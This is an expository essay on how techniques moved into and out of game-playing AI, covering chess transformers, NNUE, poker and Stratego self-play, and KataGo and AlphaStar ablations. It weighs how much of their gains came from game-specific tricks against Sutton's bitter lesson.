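AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and MuZero all use residual networks, which Microsoft researchers introduced in 2015 for recognising images. Very deep networks are difficult to train because the signal used to adjust each layer has to pass through all the layers above it. A residual block computes a correction $F(x)$ to its input $x$ and passes on $x + F(x)$. Adding $x$ gives the signal a direct route, so developers can stack dozens of blocks, whether the network is processing images or Go positions.

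The layers inside the blocks were convolutions, which also came from image recognition. They apply the same small filter at every point of a grid. Silver and colleagues explain that this suits Go because the rules are the same everywhere on the board and whether stones live or die depends on adjacent points. Convolutions suit chess less well, because pawns behave differently on different ranks and a queen can cross the board in one move. With filters three squares wide, information needs seven layers to get from one edge of a chessboard to the other.

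Transformers, which Google researchers developed for translation, don't have this limit. For each square, the network computes a score for every square on the board, turns the scores into weights, and takes a weighted average of the information on those squares. This step, called attention, connects opposite corners of the board in a single layer. But attention doesn't account for where the squares are, so the designer has to add information about position. In chess, how the designer does this matters a great deal, according to *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), an earlier paper on Leela's transformers.

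*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes the design that Leela now uses. The design treats the 64 squares like the words of a sentence. Its "geometric attention bias" adds a learned number, which depends on the whole chess position, to each attention score. The paper compares a transformer of 191 million parameters (adjustable numbers) with a convolutional network of 195 million that Leela had used in tournaments.

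| Network, playing without search | Operations per move | Elo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leela, convolutional | 12.5 billion | 2,096 |
| Leela, transformer | 7.6 billion | 2,374 |
| DeepMind's transformer (270 million parameters) | 427 billion | 2,299 |

In the full program with search, the transformer added more than 100 Elo points, though the comparison may include improvements in training as well as architecture. Leela with a transformer has beaten Stockfish to win several tournaments, but *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that Stockfish still led the Computer Chess Rating Lists in April 2026, by 3,652 to 3,444.

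The transformer is a general method, but its success in chess also depended on a part made for chess, called the geometric bias. In smaller test networks, this bias added 83 Elo points compared with a standard way of marking positions, and it let a network match the standard version with about 60% of the computation. Monroe and colleagues write that the bias is currently specialised to chess and that other fields would need their own version.

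DeepMind's network in the table, by contrast, stayed close to a standard language-model design. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) wrote each position as a string of 77 symbols. They had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position from 10 million human games, then trained the network to predict those 15 billion estimates. To play, the network scores each legal move and plays the one with the highest score, with no search. It reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against humans on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only 2,299 against other programs there.

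The network can play without search only because Stockfish had already done the searching, which took the equivalent of about 8,864 days on a single processor. AlphaZero with 400 simulations per move was still stronger, rated 2,470 against the network's 2,299 in the team's own tournament. The network also uses 56 times as much computation per move as Leela's transformer in the table above. Much of this gap arises because it evaluates each legal move separately, while Leela's network rates all moves at once.

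Ruoss and colleagues also compared their network with T82, a Leela network they describe as convolutional. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) describes T82 as a 15-layer transformer, so the comparison probably does not show how transformers perform against convolutional networks.

A smaller borrowed idea was the way the network learns to estimate the chance of winning. It chooses among 128 ranges, as if classifying images, instead of outputting a single number. *Stop Regressing* (2024) studies this change for reinforcement learning in general, and reports that on chess puzzles it closed the gap between the 270-million-parameter transformer and AlphaZero with 400 simulations.

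### NNUE, which needs the right kind of board

NNUE (efficiently updatable neural network) spread from shogi to chess. Yu Nasu designed this small network for shogi programs in 2018, Stockfish's developers adopted it in 2020, and most modern chess engines now use one. Stockfish's alpha-beta search depends on examining many positions quickly, so a large network would be too slow, but NNUE is fast enough. When Stockfish played AlphaZero in 2017, it examined 70 million positions per second, compared with AlphaZero's 80,000.

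The inputs are yes-or-no facts, such as "White's king is on g1 and there is a black knight on d5". For each true fact, the first layer adds a list of learned numbers to a running total. Suppose there are 30 pieces besides the kings and each list has 256 numbers. Computing the total from scratch takes 7,680 additions. If a knight moves, one fact becomes false and another becomes true, so the program subtracts one list and adds another, which takes 512 operations, 15 times fewer. The remaining layers are small. When a king moves, every fact that mentions it changes, and the program has to rebuild that total.

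NNUE passed from one game to another with few changes, but it depends on a game in which each move changes only a few inputs and a search that evaluates huge numbers of closely related positions. A program that learns from a video-game screen, where many pixels change with every frame, has little to gain from it. Ruoss and colleagues call the design "highly specialized" and add that Stockfish's developers trained the network on evaluations by an earlier Stockfish that used human chess knowledge. The general idea in NNUE, updating a sum instead of recomputing it, was already common in programming, and what NNUE added to it has fairly narrow uses.

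### Games with hidden information

Poker research moved away from specialised methods. Programs before 2018 kept a table of regrets for each group of similar hands. Deep CFR, which Noam Brown and three colleagues published in 2019, replaces the table with a neural network that predicts the regrets from the cards and the betting. The network generalises between similar hands, so nobody has to define the groups.

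Deep CFR did not search during play, and adding search was difficult because the value of a poker position depends on what each player believes. ReBeL (2020) handles this by treating the beliefs as part of the position. Suppose an opponent is equally likely to hold a strong or a weak hand, always bets the strong one and bets the weak one half the time. After a bet, the probability of a strong hand is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25), or two thirds. ReBeL's positions consist of the public cards and bets, and such a probability for every possible hand of both players. This lets a program search and learn from self-play much as AlphaZero does. But Schmid and colleagues note that ReBeL's developers tested it on only two games, both with hidden information.

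DeepMind's 2021 program Student of Games uses one algorithm for games with and without hidden information. It expands its search tree toward the most relevant positions, as Monte Carlo tree search does, and between expansions it updates regrets on the tree, as poker solvers do. Schmid and colleagues trained it with about as much computation as AlphaZero, which used 3,500 processes, each with one of Google's chips.

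| Game | Opponent | Result for Student of Games |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Poker (two-player, no-limit) | Slumbot, the best openly available program | won 7 ± 3 thousandths of a big blind per hand |
| Scotland Yard | PimBot, the best earlier program, with 10 million simulations per move | won 55% of games |
| Go | AlphaZero | won 2 of 400 games |

Student of Games was also weaker than AlphaZero in chess, by a smaller margin. So it covers more games than AlphaZero but plays less well in those AlphaZero already covered. The developers also kept a poker-specific simplification, cutting the choice of bets from up to 20,000 to four or five. The algorithm has to list every possible hidden state, which is feasible for the 1,326 hands of Texas hold'em but not for Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than $10^{33}$ ways.

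Work from 2025 questions whether such specialised machinery is necessary. Ordinary policy-gradient learning makes actions more likely when they turn out better than expected. In self-play with hidden information this can go in circles. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that plays too much rock learns to play paper, then scissors, then rock again. Game theorists' methods avoid the problem by averaging over past strategies or repeatedly computing best replies, both of which are awkward to combine with neural networks. Magnetic mirror descent, a method from 2023, instead changes the strategy $\pi$ in small steps:

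$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{A \sim \pi}[q(A)] - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \rho) - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_t)$$

The first term favours actions with a high value $q$. KL measures how different two strategies are. The second term keeps the new strategy close to a reference $\rho$, such as choosing at random, and the third keeps it close to the current strategy. The settings $\alpha$ and $\eta$ control how strongly these two terms act. Since PPO has rough equivalents of all three terms, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, suspected that PPO would also work if properly tuned.

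One study tested seven algorithms on five games small enough to compute exploitability exactly. Exploitability is how much a perfect opponent could win on average. The games were a version of liar's dice and four versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. Each algorithm was run with 50 combinations of settings on each game, and the best five combinations were run again with new random seeds, for 7,000 runs in all. Three of the algorithms were general policy-gradient methods, including PPO. None of the specialised methods outperformed them, and most did clearly worse.

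The result is suggestive but limited, because four of the five games are quite similar, the team tested only one method from each specialised school, and every run stopped at 10 million steps. Samuel Sokota, who led the work on magnetic mirror descent, also co-wrote the paper, though the team published its code and invites scrutiny of its tuning.

Stratego, a much larger game, provides stronger evidence. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a Stratego program that learns by regularised policy-gradient self-play. It starts with large steps and a strong pull towards random play, and reduces both together during training. A second network learns to guess the opponent's hidden pieces. During play, Ataraxos samples arrangements from these guesses instead of listing every possible one, and simulates games from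 them to improve its next move. It beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss.

The main training run used 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips for a week, and the guessing network used 4 for four days, about 3,100 chip-hours in total. Sokota and colleagues put the total cost at a few thousand dollars. They estimate that the main run used about 1/500 as much computation as DeepMind's 2022 Stratego program, which did not reach the level of the top human players. Some of the reduction may be due to newer chips, and some is due to a Stratego simulator that the team wrote to run on the chips themselves. But Ataraxos also needed only 1/30 as many games of self-play and 1/100 as many training examples, which better hardware cannot explain.

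The same techniques produced the strongest programs so far for Barrage (a shorter form of Stratego), the cooperative card game Hanabi and the Chinese card game dou dizhu. For two-player Hanabi, they needed about 100 times less computation than the previous best program. A separate team, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), had a similar result in the strategy game Generals.io. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, they trained a transformer with plain policy-gradient self-play, rewarding only wins and losses. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Both teams sped up training by having their programs learn only from the moves that mattered most. This halved the computation per training step in Generals.io and made each step 2.5 times faster in Stratego.

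### Into games and out of them

| Method | Where it began | Where it has worked since | Reach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NNUE | shogi | chess | one family of games |
| Regret methods with neural networks | poker | liar's dice, Scotland Yard | games with hidden information |
| Self-play | checkers, backgammon | most competitive games | reinforcement learning, where a contest is possible |
| Monte Carlo tree search, later with a network | Go | chess, shogi, Atari, video compression | reinforcement learning and planning |
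| Policy-gradient learning | general reinforcement learning | Dota 2, Stratego, Generals.io | reinforcement learning |
| Residual networks | image recognition | Go, chess, shogi, Atari | deep learning at large |
| Transformers | translation | chess, Stratego, Generals.io | deep learning at large |

No method that began in games has become as widespread as residual networks or transformers. Five methods, including temporal-difference learning and the classification of values, came into games from outside, while three or four that began in games have had some use elsewhere. The sample is small and contains only successes, so the exact counts mean little.

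One reason network architectures have spread further than self-play and search is that they need only data. Self-play and search need huge numbers of attempts with a clear result, and Sokota and colleagues limit their claim to decisions for which someone can build a fast, accurate simulator.

Innovations from games mostly spread to other problems that involve an opponent. Rudolph and colleagues list uses of specialised game-theoretic algorithms in network security, radar jamming, aerial combat and tests that try to make language models misbehave. They think well-tuned general methods would be simpler and might perform better in these fields too, but they tested this only on games.

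## How much of a measured gain comes from game-specific tricks?

An ablation can show how much of a measured gain comes from general methods and how much from parts made for one game. The developers remove one component, train the system again and measure how much weaker it plays. Very few developers of game programs have published ablations of both kinds of component.

Experiments on KataGo, an open-source Go program, come closest to measuring how much game-specific tricks contribute. KataGo keeps AlphaZero's basic recipe of self-play, Monte Carlo tree search and a residual network, and it starts from random play. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2019) adds six main improvements, labels four of them general and two specific to Go, and removes them one at a time to measure the effect of each.

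### Four general methods

In AlphaZero's training, a 200-move game provides 200 search results for learning which moves to play but only one game result for learning to predict the winner, because every position in the game has the same result. Shorter searches would produce more games for the same computation, but a short search rarely improves on the network's first guess, so it provides little useful data for learning moves. Playout cap randomization compromises by mixing full and short searches. Early in training, KataGo gives a random quarter of moves a full search of 600 playouts (simulations in the tree search) and the rest only 100, and it trains only on the fully searched moves. The average is 0.25 × 600 + 0.75 × 100 = 225 playouts per move, so the same computation yields about 2.7 times as many games as 600 playouts on every move would, and two-thirds of the playouts still go into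 full searches.

Forced playouts deal with a different weakness. AlphaZero's random noise makes the search try some moves that the network rates poorly, but one try is often too few, because the search may drop a move after a single bad evaluation even if ten more playouts would have shown its value. KataGo forces a minimum number of playouts on each move that the search has begun to examine in the current position. Because the network is trained to match how the search divided its playouts, without a correction it would learn to recommend moves that got playouts only because they were forced. Before training, KataGo therefore subtracts the forced playouts that the search would not otherwise have made, a step called policy target pruning.

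Global pooling is a change to the network itself. Convolutions process small neighbourhoods, but some facts about a Go position involve the whole board. For instance, a player who is well ahead should avoid risks everywhere, and the size of the lead depends on all the territory. In two or three of its blocks, KataGo's network takes some of the values computed at each point, finds their average and maximum over the board, and feeds the results back to every point. Image researchers had found similar mechanisms useful.

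The remaining general method is an auxiliary policy target. During training, the network also predicts the opponent's next reply, with a weight of 0.15 compared with 1 for the main move prediction. KataGo never uses this output in play. Facebook's Go program Darkforest had tried the idea earlier when learning to predict moves, but the idea doesn't depend on Go. In the March 2019 draft of the KataGo paper, Wu reports that informal tests showed only a very small benefit. The later ablation puts the benefit at 1.30x, so informal tests can be unreliable.

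### Two methods built on Go

In Go, the player who controls more of the board wins, after the player who moves second receives extra points called komi. KataGo's network predicts the winner, as AlphaZero's does, but during training it also predicts the winning margin and who will own each point at the end. On a 19×19 board, each finished game gives the network 361 ownership results to learn from in addition to the winner.

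Let $o(l)$ be 1 if the player to move ends up owning point $l$ and −1 if the opponent does, and let $\hat{o}(l)$ be the network's prediction, between −1 and 1. The training penalty for ownership is

$$-w_o \sum_{l} \left[\frac{1+o(l)}{2}\ln\frac{1+\hat{o}(l)}{2} + \frac{1-o(l)}{2}\ln\frac{1-\hat{o}(l)}{2}\right]$$

where $w_o$ sets the importance of this term. Suppose the network predicts 0.8 for the points under a group of stones, which means it is 90% sure that the group will survive. If the group survives, each point adds −ln 0.9 = 0.11 to the sum. If the opponent captures the group, each point adds −ln 0.1 = 2.30, and the correction applies to exactly those points. A program that learns only that it lost would need many more games to find out which group caused the loss. Wu offers this explanation as an intuition, without formal evidence. An earlier Go program, CGI, had used similar targets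 outside self-play and became mildly stronger.

The other Go-specific part is a set of domain features. KataGo's network receives 18 yes-or-no inputs for each point on the board. Nine of them give plain facts, such as where the stones are, where the last five moves were and which moves the rules forbid. The other nine come from hand-written rules about Go:

- Three inputs count a group's liberties, the empty points next to it. A group with no liberties left is captured.
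- Four inputs mark ladders, in which one player threatens capture with every move and the other cannot escape.
- Two inputs mark areas that a player holds safely even if the opponent could make any number of moves in a row.

A ladder can run across the whole board, so an input that marks ladders replaces a very deep search, much as a king-safety term does in chess. KataGo also has an extra input about komi and two small rules that shorten the end of each game. The ablation removes all of these together.

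### The two-day runs

Each ablation run lasted about two days and used the same settings as the main run, except for the missing part. Wu then had networks from all the runs play each other on the full 19×19 board and computed Elo ratings from about 147,000 games. Computation is measured in queries, where one query is one evaluation of a position by a network with 20 blocks and 256 channels per layer. An evaluation by a smaller network counts as a fraction of a query, in proportion to the number of blocks times the square of the number of channels.

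| Part removed | Wu's label | Elo after 2.5 billion queries | Factor | Doublings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 1,329 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Playout cap randomization | general | 1,242 | 1.37 | 0.45 |
| Forced playouts and target pruning | general | 1,276 | 1.25 | 0.32 |
| Global pooling | general | 1,153 | 1.60 | 0.68 |
| Auxiliary policy target | general | 1,255 | 1.30 | 0.38 |
| Ownership and score targets | Go-specific | 1,139 | 1.65 | 0.72 |
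| Game features and ending rules | Go-specific | 1,168 | 1.55 | 0.63 |

The factor measures efficiency by comparing how many queries are needed to reach the same performance. Without global pooling, the program reached 1,153 Elo after 2.5 billion queries. The full program reached that rating after about 1.6 billion, so the factor for global pooling is about 1.6 (2.5 / 1.6).

Removing a part can require changing other settings. A program without playout cap randomization still needs some number of playouts per move, so Wu tried five fixed numbers between 100 and 600. At 600 there were so few games that the network overfitted, so that run kept twice as much past data for training. The other runs mostly kept settings that suited the complete program, which may make each part look a little more valuable than it is. Each version also seems to have had only one run, so some of the difference between,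 say, 1.25 and 1.37 could be luck.

### Dividing 9.1x

Efficiency multipliers multiply together, so adding them would give the wrong shares of the total gain. Counting doublings, which is the same as comparing logarithms, is better.

- The general factors give 1.37 × 1.25 × 1.60 × 1.30 = 3.6x, or 1.83 doublings.
- The Go-specific factors give 1.65 × 1.55 = 2.6x, or 1.35 doublings.
- All six give 9.1x, or 3.19 doublings.

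The Go-specific share is 1.35 / 3.19, or about 42%. Wu calls the factors approximate. If each factor could be off by 0.1 in either direction, the share could be anywhere from 34% to 52%, though it would reach those extremes only if all the errors shifted it in the same direction.

The split between general and Go-specific gains depends at least as much on how the techniques are labeled as on the errors. Wu concludes from the ownership target that when an outcome is a sum or combination of smaller events, it probably helps to predict those events too. If the ownership and score targets therefore count as a general method, the general part rises to 5.9x and the Go-specific part falls to 1.55x, or about 20% of the doublings.

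But this argument could make almost anything general. Liberties and ladders are examples of giving a network useful inputs, which is also general advice. The ownership target relies on Go's scoring rule. Chess has no territory to count, so a chess programmer could not copy the target and would have to find other smaller events that decide the game. In its present form, the target therefore fails both tests for a general gain, and 42% is the better estimate of how much of the 9.1x another project could not simply reuse. The lower figure estimates the share that remains specific if other developers manage to rebuild the idea and get the same benefit from it.

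### From 9.1x to 50x

The best-known figure for KataGo is larger, a roughly 50-fold gain in learning efficiency over ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reimplementation of AlphaZero. KataGo also won 239 of 400 games against ELF's final network with equal numbers of playouts. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) credits KataGo's changes with gains of several orders of magnitude over programs such as ELF, but a factor of 50 is less than two orders of magnitude.

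Dividing 50 by 9.1 leaves a factor of about 5.5 that the six ablations don't explain. Wu suspects that the ablations understate the speedup, because global pooling, forced playouts and the auxiliary policy target had little effect at first and were still becoming more effective when the two-day runs stopped. Some of the remaining difference probably comes from infrastructure and implementation, which Wu could not test without the thousands of chips that Facebook and Google had.

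KataGo also differs from ELF in ways that no published ablation isolates. It began training with a network of 6 blocks and 96 channels and moved to larger ones as it improved. By the block-and-channel formula, a query to the small network takes about 1/24 as much compute as one to a network of 20 blocks and 256 channels. A large network is also least useful in the early games, when the program is weak. Starting small is a general method, and it could account for a good part of the missing 5.5x.

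The compute estimates are also crude. Wu counted the queries for KataGo, but the figure for ELF comes from multiplying an average game length by 1,600 playouts per move and subtracting 20% for positions the search had already evaluated.

The multiplier also depends on the opponent and the level of play. The later version of the paper gives a factor of 10 against Leela Zero, instead of 50. The March 2019 draft, which describes an earlier and shorter KataGo run, has enough data to calculate the ratio at several levels of play.

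| Approximate level | Leela Zero, billions of queries | KataGo, billions of queries | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong club player | 46 | 0.56 | 82x |
| Top amateur | 85 | 2.5 | 34x |
| Strong professional | 157 | 30 | 5x |

Part of the early advantage comes from bugs that slowed the first 10–15% of Leela Zero's run. Even so, the gain varies a lot, which a single headline number doesn't show. The ablations stopped at 2.5 billion queries, which was enough for top amateur play in the earlier run, so the product of the gains they measured and the 50x figure describe different stages of training.

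If the unexplained 5.5x contains nothing specific to Go, the two Go-specific methods account for about 24% of the doublings in the 50x gain. If all of it is specific to Go, the Go-specific share is about 68%. The lower end seems much more likely, because the known candidates for explaining the 5.5x are network size, longer training and engineering. The engineering gains may not be algorithmic progress at all.

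### Why the factors need not multiply

The proportion of computation that each part saves often depends on whether the others are present, but multiplying the six factors assumes that it doesn't. The table shows two imaginary programs, each with two improvements, A and B.

| | Overlapping parts | Parts that need each other |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computation with neither | 12 | 12 |
| With A only | 4 | 12 |
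| With B only | 4 | 12 |
| With both | 3 | 3 |
| Factor from removing one part | 1.33 | 4 |
| Product of the two factors | 1.8x | 16x |
| True joint gain | 4x | 4x |

If A and B do similar jobs, multiplying the gains measured by removing each one separately underestimates their combined gain, because the remaining one still provides most of it. If each is useless without the other, removing either eliminates the whole gain, so the product counts it twice.

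Some of the gains from KataGo's techniques probably overlap. Playout cap randomization and the ownership target both address the shortage of information about who wins, the first by producing more games and the second by getting more information from each game. Either would probably be worth more without the other. Since the first is general and the second is specific to Go, the ablations can't determine whether to count the shared part of the gain as general or Go-specific. Forced playouts and target pruning clearly depend on each other, but Wu removed them together, so their joint factor doesn't count the same gain twice.

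One more run with all six parts removed would have shown how far the product is from the joint gain. Measuring every combination would have taken 2⁶ = 64 runs, or 128 days at two days each.

An older Go experiment did test removing all the techniques at once. *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (2014) trains a small network, with four convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, to predict the moves in recorded games. The network predicted 36.77% of moves correctly with every technique and 33.45% with none.

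| Technique removed | Accuracy | Loss in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ko constraints (points forbidden by the repetition rule) | 36.55% | 0.22 |
| Edge encoding | 36.81% | −0.04 |
| Masked training | 36.31% | 0.46 |
| Liberties | 35.65% | 1.12 |
| Reflection preserving (treating mirror images alike) | 34.95% | 1.82 |
| All five | 33.45% | 3.32 |

The separate losses add up to 3.58 points, only slightly more than the joint loss of 3.32. Adding only liberties to the bare network gained 1.03 points, close to the 1.12 that the full network lost without them. So the parts were nearly independent here. This is weak evidence about KataGo, because supervised learning from recorded games doesn't have the shortage of results that makes two of KataGo's methods overlap.

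The same table gives another rough split. Liberties and ko constraints are clearly specific to Go, and they account for 1.34 of the 3.58 points, or 37%. If reflection also counts as specific, because it relies on the symmetry of the Go board, the share rises to 88%. The lower number seems fairer, since photographs and many other board games also have mirror symmetry. Both percentages are shares of the gain in accuracy, and converting them into computation requires knowing how much longer the weaker networks would have had to train.

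### AlphaStar's human data

The second large case comes from StarCraft II, in which two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active human players. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, report a set of ablations that includes human data. Self-play alone struggles in StarCraft because a new strategy may need thousands of correct steps before it pays off, and a program that tries it clumsily just loses. AlphaStar used records of human games in three ways:

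1. Before any self-play, the network learned to imitate 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%.
2. During reinforcement learning, it paid a penalty for choosing actions with probabilities far from those of the imitating network.
3. In some training games, it received a human strategy to follow and extra reward for following it. The strategy was a summary, which the developers called $z$, of a human player's first 20 buildings and units and of everything that player built during the game.

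The test used a simplified set-up with one map, one of the game's three races on both sides, and 10 billion training steps. Each rating is based on 11,000 games, and a program that never acts has a rating of zero.

| Version | Elo |
| --- | --- |
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same with the penalty | 1,400 |
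| The same with the strategy summary $z$ | 1,540 |

The game's own "very easy" computer opponent rates 418, far above the version without human data. Reinforcement learning after imitation added only 84 points without the penalty that keeps the network close to human play, and 464 points with it.

These figures don't give an efficiency multiplier. Every version trained for the same number of steps, so the figures show performance at a fixed budget, and the version without human data might not have reached 1,540 at any budget. Elo points from the two programs also aren't comparable, because a 400-point lead means winning about 84% of games on AlphaStar's scale and about 91% on the usual scale.

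The split between game-specific and general gains again depends on how the parts are labeled. Vinyals and colleagues write that AlphaStar's network components, learning algorithm and training against varied opponents apply widely, and that imitation does too, but only where enough human demonstrations exist. They name only one part as requiring knowledge of StarCraft, the choice of what to put in $z$. That part came last and added 140 points, about 10% of the 1,391 that human data added in total.

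One can also count the replays themselves as game-specific knowledge, since they are useless for Dota or chess. On that view, human data accounts for 1,391 of the 1,540 points, or 90%. DeepMind (2019) lists imitation learning among AlphaStar's general-purpose techniques. The algorithm is general-purpose, but the gain also depended on the replays, so a developer working on a task without a large archive of human attempts could not reproduce it.

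The order of the steps also affects these numbers. KataGo's ablations remove one part from a complete program, while AlphaStar's add parts one after another. The gains from AlphaStar's additions sum exactly to the total, but an early addition gets credit for gains that a later one might have produced.

AlphaStar's other ablations test general methods, and some of the effects are large. With the strategy summary $z$ in place, adding opponents trained to find weaknesses raised the rating from 1,540 to 1,824, twice the gain from $z$. Four successive design changes, including a transformer, raised the imitating network's win rate against the game's "elite" computer opponent from 0% to 87%.

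### How far the cases agree

In both programs, the parts that their developers label game-specific account for less than half of the measured gain, at about 42% of the doublings in KataGo and 10% of the human-data points in AlphaStar. Both shares depend heavily on how one disputed item is classified. In KataGo, the item is a training target that expresses a general idea in Go's terms, and counting it as general halves the game-specific share. In AlphaStar, it is a large archive of human play, and counting it as game-specific raises the share ninefold. KataGo trained on no human games, so it provides no evidence on how to classify such archives.

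Estimates for a single trick agree somewhat better. KataGo's two Go-specific parts saved factors of 1.65 and 1.55, and the chess-specific position bias in Leela's transformer saved 40%, a factor of about 1.7. Three numbers from two games are too few to establish a typical value, but one good trick in a modern neural program seems to save less than a factor of two. Game knowledge contributed far more in older programs, which relied on it for most of their evaluation.

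Other published tests are small or cover only one kind of innovation. OpenAI's short run without shaped rewards gives no factor at champion level. In *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, Trudeau and Bowling (2023) add some of KataGo's other methods to their own program for Connect Four and 9×9 Go. Their results are more useful for judging whether methods transfer than for estimating how much of a gain comes from game-specific tricks. *When Search Teaches Style* (2025) isolates the effect of hand-written tactical guidance in Gomoku and Go, with matched computation for the guided and unguided programs. Its 15 main runs took about 102 GPU-hours, and the budget allowed only three random seeds, while a proper estimate of the variance would have needed ten or more.

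Such ablations are scarce largely because each one requires training the system again. The two-day KataGo runs probably took around 40 GPU-days each, if they used about as many chips as the main run in the March 2019 draft. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* puts the training of KataGo's later networks at more than 15,000 GPU-days. The two-day runs don't show whether the Go features are still worth 1.55x at that scale, and repeating the six removals there would take about 90,000 GPU-days.

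## Do game-specific tricks keep their value as computation grows?

A well-known argument about AI research predicts that tricks such as KataGo's Go features lose their value as training runs grow.

### The bitter lesson and a reply

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, describes four steps that he finds repeated in 70 years of AI research:

1. Researchers build their own knowledge of a field into their programs.
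2. This always helps in the short term.
3. In the long run the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge can even hold back further progress.
4. A breakthrough eventually comes from an opposing approach, which puts far more computation into search and learning.

Sutton's explanation is that researchers plan as if their computation were fixed, in which case using human knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve a program. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and far more of it becomes available over a period slightly longer than a typical research project. He thinks search and learning are the two methods that can use any amount of computation.

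The third step combines a weaker claim, that built-in knowledge stops mattering, with a stronger one, that it does harm. Sutton gives two reasons for the harm. Time spent building in knowledge can't be spent on methods that scale, and the knowledge complicates a program in ways that make extra computation harder to use.

Sutton's examples in "The Bitter Lesson" are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The chess example is weaker than he suggests. He describes Deep Blue's 1997 defeat of Kasparov as a victory of massive search over human understanding of chess, but Deep Blue's chips recognised about 8,000 chess patterns and grandmasters prepared its opening book. Its win is evidence that chess knowledge combined with a great deal of search beats chess knowledge combined with little search.

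The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within about a week in *A Better Lesson*. He points out that convolutional networks, a major success in image recognition, contain some human design, because their filters work the same way everywhere in the picture. He thinks a network that had to learn this for itself would need many orders of magnitude more computation. Sutton also mentions convolution as one of the few notions that modern vision systems still build in, so the two mostly disagree about whether it counts as knowledge.

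Brooks also argues that learning shifts human work instead of removing it, because people still design the network, choose the training method, and collect and label the data. He wants to count everything a solution requires, including this work. An efficiency multiplier leaves out human labour, whether people are writing chess features or labelling photographs.

Brooks also questions whether computation will keep growing, citing computer architects who saw the doubling time for computation on a single chip stretching from one year to twenty. If computation budgets stopped growing, Sutton's argument would lose its force and built-in knowledge would keep its value. Developers have nevertheless found more computation for language models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach and colleagues, puts the growth at about seven orders of magnitude in a decade.

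A commenter on Brooks's post suggests that designers should encode knowledge that rules out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones. The symmetry of a Go board meets this standard almost perfectly, because a position and its mirror image have the same value. A fixed penalty for an exposed king in chess can make a program reject good moves, because an exposed king is sometimes safe.

### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

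Go is one of Sutton's main examples, and DeepMind's programs allow a partial test because each dropped some of the knowledge built into the one before it.

| Built into the program | AlphaGo | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human expert games as training data | yes | no | no |
| Hand-engineered Go inputs | a few | no | no |
| Symmetry of the board | yes | yes | no |
| Rules of the game | yes | yes | yes |

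The programs became stronger as their designers removed game-specific knowledge. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero beat the published version of AlphaGo by 100 games to 0. AlphaZero needed eight hours of training to surpass the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. It also beat a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days.

These results show that superhuman Go did not require human games or hand-engineered inputs, but they do not show that removing them helped. AlphaGo Zero also merged AlphaGo's two networks into one and changed how the program learned from search, so matches between the finished programs cannot separate the effects of these changes. AlphaZero's developers also did not try to equal the strength of the AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days, which still used the board's symmetry.

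The earlier programs used symmetry to get eight times as much training data. During search, they also rotated or reflected the board at random before each evaluation, which partly cancelled out the network's biases. AlphaZero did neither, and it needed about 1.2 times as much computation to reach the three-day program's level, estimated roughly from the number of self-play games. The eightfold increase in data therefore reduced the computation needed by much less than a factor of eight, though other differences between the programs also affect the comparison.

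In chess and shogi, AlphaZero's network represents a move as a square on the board and a direction of travel. In a smaller experiment, Silver and colleagues instead used a plain list of all possible moves, which has no built-in geometry. Training was slightly slower with the list, but the final result was almost identical, which is consistent with Sutton's weaker claim.

Other evidence suggests that game-specific tricks can remain valuable. AlphaStar depended heavily on human data, at least at the computing budget DeepMind tested. Wu gave KataGo the kind of Go knowledge that DeepMind had removed from its own programs, and this helped a project without thousands of chips. A trick's value can depend on how much computation the developers have.

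### What strong engines still build in

Go may also be an unusually favourable case for Sutton's argument. Plaat writes that no scientist found successful hand-written heuristics for Go, whereas the game-specific approach worked well in chess and shogi.

In 2017, AlphaZero gained more Elo in chess from extra thinking time than Stockfish did, which suggested that its advantage would grow with faster computers. But in April 2026, Stockfish still led Leela, which uses AlphaZero's method. Stockfish and Leela both keep parts made for chess, such as the geometric bias in Leela's transformer. KataGo's published design also keeps its Go-specific inputs and its ownership target.

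Stockfish's alpha-beta search relies heavily on rules about which moves to skip. Silver and colleagues list many such rules in the 2016 version of the program. In null-move pruning, the program tests what happens if the player passes. If the position is still so good that the opponent would never have allowed it, the program skips the branch, because a real move should be better than a pass. This reasoning fails in rare positions where every move makes things worse, so the program also needs a rule for recognising those. Other rules extend the search after a check, or estimate which side gains from a series of captures.

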